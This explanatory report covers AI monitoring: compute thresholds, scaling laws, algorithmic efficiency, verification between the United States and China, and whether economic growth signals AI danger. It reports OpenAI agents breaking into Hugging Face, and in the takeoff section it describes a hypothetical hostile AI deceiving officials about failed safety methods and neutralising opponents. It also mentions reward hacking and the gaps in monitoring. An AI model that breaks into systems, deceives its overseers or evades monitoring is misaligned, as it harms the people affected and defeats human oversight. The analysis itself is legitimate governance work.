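# What Compute and Economic Data Can and Cannot Reveal About Dangerous AI, and the Problem of Detecting Secret Programmes

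## What are AI monitors trying to detect, and what can they see?

AI monitoring means gathering evidence about who is building advanced AI, how capable the systems are, and what their owners plan to do with them. Governments do this through regulators and intelligence services, while research groups and journalists use satellite photographs, customs records and company accounts. Nearly all of them work from indicators, which are observable signs, such as a new data centre or a surge in chip imports, that analysts use to infer what they can't see directly.

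An AI model is a file that monitors cannot see from outside. It holds a very long list of numbers, which a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A photograph of the building that houses the model does not show whether its owner uses it to draft advertising copy or to break into a power company's control systems. The hardest cases concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Because the term is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it in 2026, but it can still do any harm it could do in 2024.

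AI monitors are trying to detect three kinds of danger: a capability for large-scale harm, such as helping an attacker make a biological weapon; the loss of human control over a system; and a decisive military advantage for one state. The term "AI danger" is often used more broadly, to include problems such as biased hiring software. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts loss of control among the most worrying risks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) covers military advantage. In its scenario, the first state to build a system that surpasses people in nearly every field gains a lead in cyberattack, drones and missile defence that its rivals may never close. Each danger requires different evidence. A tester with access to a model can look for a capability for harm. Loss of control depends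 on how a model behaves once people rely on it. To judge military advantage, a monitor has to understand and compare two programmes, including its own side's.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what each step leaves behind

AI development starts with chips. A company such as Nvidia designs processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, a factory makes them, and the buyer installs tens or hundreds of thousands in a data centre with heavy power and cooling equipment. Analysts compare these sites in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Acquiring and installing the chips is the most conspicuous step in the process. Wasil and colleagues list the traces it leaves: cooling units visible in commercial satellite images, heat visible in infrared, large loads on the electricity grid, customs entries for the hardware, and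 big payments to chip makers. An owner can hide some of these traces, for example by building underground or buying through shell companies.

Data and algorithms leave much less evidence for outsiders to detect. The data are text, code, images and recordings that the developer collects from the web, buys under licence or generates with other models. The algorithms are the model's structure and the training procedure that sets its parameters. Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, a gain researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Anyone who has the algorithms can copy them in seconds. Unless the developer publishes a paper or a researcher talks, an outsider may see nothing.

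The next stage is training, which begins with pretraining. The chips work together for weeks or months while the model predicts the next fragment of text and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers after each error. Engineers measure a run in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. If one H100 sustains around 4 × 10^14 operations a second, such a run takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or roughly 290,000 chip-days, so 10,000 chips would need about a month. A run ten times larger would need ten times the chips or ten months. An outside observer can detect the heavy power use but can infer little from it beyond the fact that the chips are busy.

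Further training turns a text predictor into a useful model. Developers show the model good answers, or give it thousands of problems with checkable solutions and reinforce whatever worked. This phase can greatly improve abilities such as programming, and it can add or remove the habit of refusing dangerous requests. It doesn't require a new building. The last step is inference, which means running the finished model. Use by customers leaves public traces such as prices, user numbers and scores from independent testers. If only the developer uses the model, it leaves none of these traces, though the developer still has an electricity bill.

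### The chain from inputs to effects

In order, these steps run from physical inputs to changes in the economy, and none of them includes intentions.

| Link | What outsiders can see | How it bears on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: chips, power, staff | A good deal, for large sites | Makes a dangerous system possible |
| Research results | Only what developers publish or insiders leak | Can raise capability with no new hardware |
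| Model capabilities | Little without access to the model; partial test results after release | Direct |
| Use | Public products, but rarely internal or military work | Direct, since harm happens here |
| Economic effects: revenue, jobs, output | Plenty, after a delay | Mostly a late sign |
| Intentions (apart from the chain) | Almost nothing, short of spying or informants | Decides what people do with a capable system |

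Chips and economic effects are easier to observe than the capabilities of AI systems, where most of the danger lies. Monitors who count chips have to guess at those capabilities, which also depend on research results that may be secret. Those who study employment figures have to infer what systems exist from their effects, and a system that nobody has put on sale may have had none.

Capability is difficult to establish even with close access to the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, notes that developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models because techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still inadequate. An honest developer may therefore give an inspector a wrong answer.

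Monitors have to assess intentions separately from equipment because the same equipment can serve very different plans. *AI Frontiers* gives the example of American analysts who notice that China is stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. That would be a false alarm, and the opposite error is a missed detection, as when an intelligence service overlooks a powerful new model design because its rival bought no unusual hardware to build it. A monitor who raises the alarm on weaker evidence will miss fewer dangers but give more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both errors.

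### Who needs to know what

States considering an agreement on AI need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party keeps the rules. Wasil and colleagues say it should be very likely to detect any violation, and should do so before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. These states also want to prove their own compliance without revealing secrets. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that confidence in each other's compliance could let the United States and China cooperate on a wider range of risks.

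A state that fears a rival but has no agreement to verify wants to estimate how far the rival has got. It has no right to inspect the rival's sites, so it relies on spies and on national technical means, which are its own remote tools such as satellites and signals interception. It may also be considering whether to sabotage what it finds, which makes a mistaken estimate far more dangerous.

Regulators want to know what a particular company's model can do and what has gone wrong with it. They have legal powers in principle, but in practice they often have to take the developer's word. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed such laws. The main federal testing centre has a budget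 of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, although British developers released only one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it spreads oversight across several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a model.

The White House obtained a voluntary accord from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in September 2026. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee, none of them backed by an enforceable federal requirement.

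The public is in the weakest position. It sees products, announcements, published test scores and economic statistics, and it has to judge from these whether officials and companies are describing the risk honestly.

### Three separate detection tasks

AI monitors try to find unknown sites, learn what known sites do, and learn what people intend. These are separate tasks, and success at one helps only a little with the others. A government could photograph every data centre in a country, for example, and still not know what runs inside them.

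Monitors find sites mostly by physical search. They look for undeclared facilities, which a party has not reported to them, because they fear a covert project, an AI programme whose existence or true purpose its owner conceals. Satellites, grid data, customs records and financial intelligence all help, and none of them requires the target's consent.

Learning what a known site does usually requires access, or equipment that both sides trust. Wasil and colleagues think an analyst with a reasonably accurate reading of the electricity entering a data centre could estimate how many operations its chips perform, but that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The estimate also would not distinguish training a forbidden model from answering customers' questions, because both could use the same number of operations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names several properties that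 monitors could verify today or fairly soon: how much compute a developer has and how it divides it between training and inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed an agreed safety procedure. The list does not include what the finished model can do, but the Board describes a partial way to check this. Using a feature of recent chips called confidential computing, an evaluator could run a private test on a private model, so that each side learns only the result. The Board doubts that this protection would hold against every technique available to a state.

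Finding out what a developer intends requires human sources. Most of the ten verification methods in the survey by Wasil and colleagues concern buildings, chips, power or money. Two might reveal people's plans, namely encouraging whistleblowers and inspecting the developer itself through interviews and document audits. Both depend on staff who know the plan and are willing and able to reveal it. Plans can also change in an afternoon, far faster than the many months it takes to build a data centre.

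### What the United States and China have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese text, published in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI and none on verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel. It was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the arrangement as confidence-building because it has no enforcement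 or verification mechanism and restrains neither side. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue. Written verification terms would need more openness than Trump seems to want. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

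### Why compute became the favoured thing to monitor

If the two governments ever write such terms, they will probably begin with compute, meaning the computing power used to build or run an AI system, or the stock of chips that supplies it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons. Compute is necessary, and the amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because at large scale it requires buildings and electricity. It is excludable because a government can withhold chips, as the United States does through export controls, whereas nobody can withhold a method that is already public. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Finally, it is concentrated. One firm, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a monitoring system would need the cooperation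 of relatively few companies.

The Board sketches a reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute supplier would check that notice before granting access. The idea is close to existing law, because the European Union and California already attach duties to models whose training exceeds a compute threshold.

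Compute monitoring has practical gaps. A developer can rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction, and smugglers can divert chips before anyone registers them. Tamper-resistant monitoring hardware inside the chips might close some of these gaps. Some experts estimate that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The supply of chips may also become less concentrated. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

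A deeper limit is that chips are necessary for a frontier-scale training run, but having them doesn't prove that one is happening. If monitors are sure that a country has very few chips and rents none abroad, they can rule out such a run there. Finding many chips shows only that a run is possible, as it is at any large cloud company. A low chip count also becomes less reassuring as algorithms improve and a given capability requires fewer chips. *AI Frontiers* therefore proposes monitoring new algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data alongside hardware, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, needed considerably less money and infrastructure than American frontier models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

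## How well does computing power predict what an AI system can do?

When developers build two AI models in the same year with similar methods, the one trained with more compute is usually more capable. Compute predicts capability less well over several years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A monitor can therefore infer a good deal about a model's capability from the size of its training run if they know roughly when and how the developer carried it out, but much less if they don't.

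### Scaling laws

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it predicts text. Researchers call a model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text, or token, its loss. It is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. If a developer adds compute and enlarges the model and its data in balance, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

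L(C) = E + A / C^α

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is a floor no model can get below, because some of what people write is unpredictable. With α at 0.05, close to early estimates for language models, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. The gains shrink in absolute terms but are predictable, so a developer can estimate A and α by training a series of smaller models, then use the curve to estimate the loss of a larger one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasts of this kind. Jared Kaplan helped to establish the scaling laws in 2020 and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

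The formula predicts loss, but the relationship between loss and useful or dangerous abilities is much less regular. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares the abilities of successive models with their loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Models below 0.8 had what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss.

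Figures for three OpenAI models show that ability can rise with computing power but also depends on later training. The figures are Kaplan's, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, used more compute and had a lower loss (0.876 against 0.904), which means it predicted better. It also scored 137 against GPT-4o's 127 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third model, o3, scored 149, although its loss of 0.902 was barely lower than GPT-4o's. Its lead came from later training, which the loss doesn't measure.

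### How a fixed amount of compute buys more each year

Researchers account for better algorithms by measuring effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency is set to 1 at a reference date. If later methods reach the same result with a quarter of the operations, efficiency is 4, and a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Counting chips can reveal only physical compute, but a model's abilities follow effective compute.

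Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency improves g-fold each year. After t years it needs 10^26 / g^t FLOP. The last column below gives the number of H100 chips that could finish the run in 30 days, at the speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second used earlier. Today's run would take about 96,000 chips.

| Yearly gain (g) | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 30-day run after two years |
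|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 11,000 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | Just under 1,000 |

If g is 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a little over two years; if g is 10, this takes one year. As the requirement falls, more companies and states can reach that capability without exceeding a legal or treaty limit fixed in FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) base their analysis of AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* on this decline, asking how small the necessary compute can become before each enforcement measure stops working.

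The best-known estimate of g comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so g was about 2.8. The uncertainty range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. Image recognition improved more slowly. The same paper cites Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

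Newer evidence suggests faster gains, but it measures training time rather than the number of operations. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers race to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports a 33-fold speedup since May 2024, which is between five- and sixfold a year over roughly two years. Some of the speedup came from keeping the chips busier, which saves time without reducing operations, and the model is tiny compared with frontier models.

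The evidence for frontier developers is only indirect. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in 2026 and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If algorithmic progress had also doubled its pace, a g of 3 would have become 9, because two years' gains would now fit into one. That estimate is generous, because extra compute also raises scores and may explain some of the speed-up. A g of about 3 is well supported as a long-run average, and 10 is plausible for the leading companies in 2026, though nobody has shown it.

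People often confuse g with the rate at which running a model gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This price falls when chips get cheaper, when developers serve a smaller model, or when they accept lower margins, and none of these changes the compute needed to train a model. Using 13 for g in the formula above would greatly overstate how fast a training threshold decays.

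### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

The worked example assumes that g is the same for everybody, but it probably isn't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from those years one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency each had contributed. The innovations they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They found most of the missing improvement when they compared designs across a range of sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only modestly more efficient than its predecessor at small scale, but its advantage grows as a developer uses more compute.

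*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A technique might save 10 per cent of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and make training four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who copied it with a few dozen chips would gain almost nothing.

If the big innovations need big runs, then published or stolen methods help a small hidden project less than headline estimates of g suggest, and the actors who gain most are those with data centres that monitors can see. Testing such ideas also takes large experiments. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) infers from Gundlach's result that researchers who want to push the frontier will need more compute and so become easier to detect, although the same paper cites evidence that developers worked out about half of the innovations in two recent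 models on very small clusters. However, scale-dependence slows the decay of a threshold mostly for the smallest runs, by actors who were far from the frontier anyway. The example above goes from 10^26 down to 10^24 FLOP, and 10^24 is still a large run by the standards of these experiments.

### Training after the main run

Pretraining used to account for nearly all the compute used to build a model, so the amount of pretraining compute was a fair measure of the total. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Developers build these models with heavy reinforcement learning, training them on problems with checkable answers, and the models learn to work through a long chain of steps before they answer.

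Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that this let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer who would once have spent about $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch adds that total development costs may not have fallen, because the experiments behind the new techniques also use compute. An analyst who kept judging models by their pretraining compute would have been wrong by a factor of ten within months.

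According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss (0.279), but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

The gains are uneven, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. Later training seems to bring the largest gains in the abilities that developers choose to train. A monitor who wants to know whether a model has become better at finding software flaws, for example, would learn more from a list of its training tasks than from its FLOP count.

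### More compute when the model runs

A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or try many times. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the actual chance is usually lower. Repeated attempts help when answers can be checked automatically, as in breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

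None of this adds to the training total. A state with a mediocre model and many chips may therefore get better results than the model's training compute would suggest. A rule about single training runs would miss this danger, which a count of all the state's chips would reveal. Measured loss can also miss gains in capability. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises a model's capability without changing its measured loss.

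### Distillation and DeepSeek-R1

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can imitate worked solutions instead of discovering how to solve problems by trial and error, so it needs far less compute than the teacher did.

When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, it compared two ways of training smaller models to reason. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had produced, to train smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta, a method called distillation. It also trained one of the Alibaba models, with 32 billion parameters, by large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. On a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent, while the distilled version of the same model solved about 73 per cent.

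Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of an existing teacher model, so it helps followers more than leaders. A follower's copy can still do harm, even if it took little compute to train. Distillation also makes compute counts misleading, because the student's total leaves out the operations used to train the teacher.

People often misread DeepSeek's famous cost figures. DeepSeek made R1 by further training an earlier model, V3. The company said in its December 2024 technical report that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that the reinforcement learning and related work for R1 cost a further $294,000.

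The first figure covers only V3's official training. The report says it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and because it is a rental price, it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for equipment. The company used 2,048 chips for V3, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. The figure also doesn't account for anything V3 may have learned from other companies' models. DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained AI-generated text.

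So the sum that startled investors was the marginal cost of one successful run, and building a company capable of that run cost far more. The run itself was small, though. A standard approximation of training compute multiplies the number of parameters active for each token by the number of tokens, and then by six. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's extra training added perhaps 5 per cent. The model that surprised senior American officials had therefore used about a third of the compute that would have triggered the strictest legal threshold at the time.

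### Would loss be a better gauge than compute?

OpenAI's post of November 2026 proposed that developers report loss and agree on limits based on it. Loss is attractive for this purpose because better algorithms lower it just as extra chips do, so it reflects effective compute, at least for pretraining.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's record for METR, which covers the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fitted two straight lines to the results by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

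A steady rise in compute can't explain the bend. If compute grows by the same factor every year, under the scaling formula the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so each absolute drop is smaller than the last. Either compute must have jumped suddenly or methods must have improved in a burst. OpenAI attributes the bend mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that METR should have treated a more mundane explanation as the default. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary research gains arrived together. If so, the steep line reflects delayed gains and should flatten.

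The record can't settle the question, because OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. The measurement may also be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the early part of the curve. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, which thezvi doubts, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If loss were a dependable proxy for capability, the index should have accelerated too.

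In principle, models from different companies can be compared. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test, splitting the text in the same way, and got 0.819. Other companies would first have to agree on a common test and unit.

Kaplan raises more fundamental objections to a limit based on loss. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Companies could also make their loss look worse with almost no commercial harm, for example by changing how they finish pretraining, because customers don't choose models by their loss. And a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its users want. Kaplan works for a competitor of the company that made the proposal, but OpenAI's own figures support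 his first objection. Outside monitors face a more basic difficulty, because they can find a data centre by satellite but can't measure a model's loss without access to the model.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have so far stuck with compute. The main rules set these levels:

| Law | Training compute | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk; the provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
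| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents; those with revenue above $500 million have further duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Both American figures go back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The European threshold works as a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

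In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before, and techniques applied after pretraining could make a model much more capable with little extra compute. She expected fixed thresholds to miss real risks, and recommended that governments use thresholds that change over time and combine compute with other measures.

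Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter and then test the models it caught, and argued that compute tracks capability well enough for this purpose. A developer knows the figure before training starts, it is cheap to measure, and outsiders can check it, a combination they found in no other measure. They warned against using compute to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

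The two positions overlap, since Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude proxy and that thresholds would need updating. They disagree about which errors to expect. Missed detections are more serious than false alarms when compute is used as a filter, because later tests will clear a harmless model that was flagged, but nobody tests a model that the filter let through.

In 2025, one could still expect false alarms to be the main problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 operations. Regulators would have to examine a growing number of increasingly ordinary models. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, and rising with it, would capture only about 15 models a year.

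On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the company had clarified that this included reinforcement learning. A reply to that post argued that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Even so, some of the world's leading models had used less than that amount, which is the threshold American states use to define a frontier model.

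Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who announced this, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left one serious event outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. In that event, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in California and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The cut is about the size the worked example would predict. At g = 3, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would have needed a little over 5 × 10^24 by June 2026.

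Hooker was right, then, about missed detections at 10^26, but the problem lies more with the number lawmakers chose than with Heim and Koessler's filter. A limit of 10^25 would probably catch most of the models that Anthropic described, but it would raise more false alarms and would still have missed DeepSeek-R1. A lower limit also won't work for long. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if nothing held back the pace of its research.

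He also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. The case for monitoring therefore rests on a company's total compute rather than on any single training run. A company that trains its best model on 5 × 10^25 FLOP may use many times as much on the research that made such an efficient run possible, and outsiders can find the buildings that house the chips for that research.

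## Could AI become dangerous before economic statistics change?

Economic statistics record what happens after firms have bought AI systems, reorganised their work and produced more. This can take years, whereas an attacker needs only one system that works. Some dangers have already appeared without any economic warning. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when American economic growth was close to its historical average. People who study AI risk disagree about whether the worst dangers, such as losing control of AI altogether, could also appear without economic warning.

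### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a given period. Forecasters have often used its growth to define milestones for AI, a practice Daniel Kokotajlo argues against in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He quotes Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, so such software could raise growth to about 30 per cent. The definition concerns what the software could do, so a system could meet it while actual growth stayed at 3 per cent.

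In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI system, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already brings almost as much growth and almost as great military capabilities. He therefore expected a slow takeoff, in which world output would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so economic statistics would show several years of extraordinary growth before the most powerful systems appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff, with no such warning, about a one-in-three chance.

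Kokotajlo thought that what matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that both definitions measured the wrong thing. This point could come when a hostile system is deployed, or years earlier if weaker systems have already done enough damage. People would probably lose influence gradually.

Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays. Which comes first depends on when the relevant capabilities appear and how long they then take to have their effect. Anyone who relies on growth as a warning has to explain why world output would speed up before the point of no return. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come first, though he stressed that his arguments were not conclusive.

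One of his reasons is that the skills needed to win a war or a political struggle may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy. Another is that new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A political faction could make good use of one brilliant AI adviser that cost a million dollars a day to run, but AI can't replace workers across the economy until it is cheaper than they are.

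He also argues that economic effects would be delayed because firms have to design and test products, build factories and displace established competitors, and regulators may hold them back. Conquest can be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Instead of conquering anything, a hostile system might only have to persuade officials that its developers' safety method had worked when it had failed, and many respected people would already be telling officials the same thing.

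In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, as Christiano's test requires, but by then the point of no return has passed.

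Kokotajlo also offered European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because growth before 1700 was already unusually fast by the standards of the more distant past. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14 per cent a year for centuries. At that rate, a population would have grown more than 4,000-fold in the 6,000 years to 1000 AD, but rough estimates suggest that the world's population grew closer to fiftyfold. Someone with good long-run figures might have noticed the change, but nobody in 1700 had them.

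In a later review of his post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo stood by it but reported that Christiano was still unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy a system and speed up the economy before anyone built a substantially better one. He also objected to the historical precedent, and Kokotajlo took that objection seriously. One reader on LessWrong agreed that forecasters should focus on danger instead of growth but was not yet persuaded that danger would come first. The same reader saw only about a one in five chance that language models would push annual growth above 20 per cent within ten years, but expected AI persuasion to cause harm in that time.

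Since 2020, AI models have improved enormously while economic growth has stayed ordinary. This supports Kokotajlo's weaker claim, that AI capability can advance without growth speeding up. It doesn't settle his stronger claim about the point of no return, and Christiano could answer that systems powerful enough to test Christiano's forecast have not yet been in use for long.

### How large changes can leave growth figures flat

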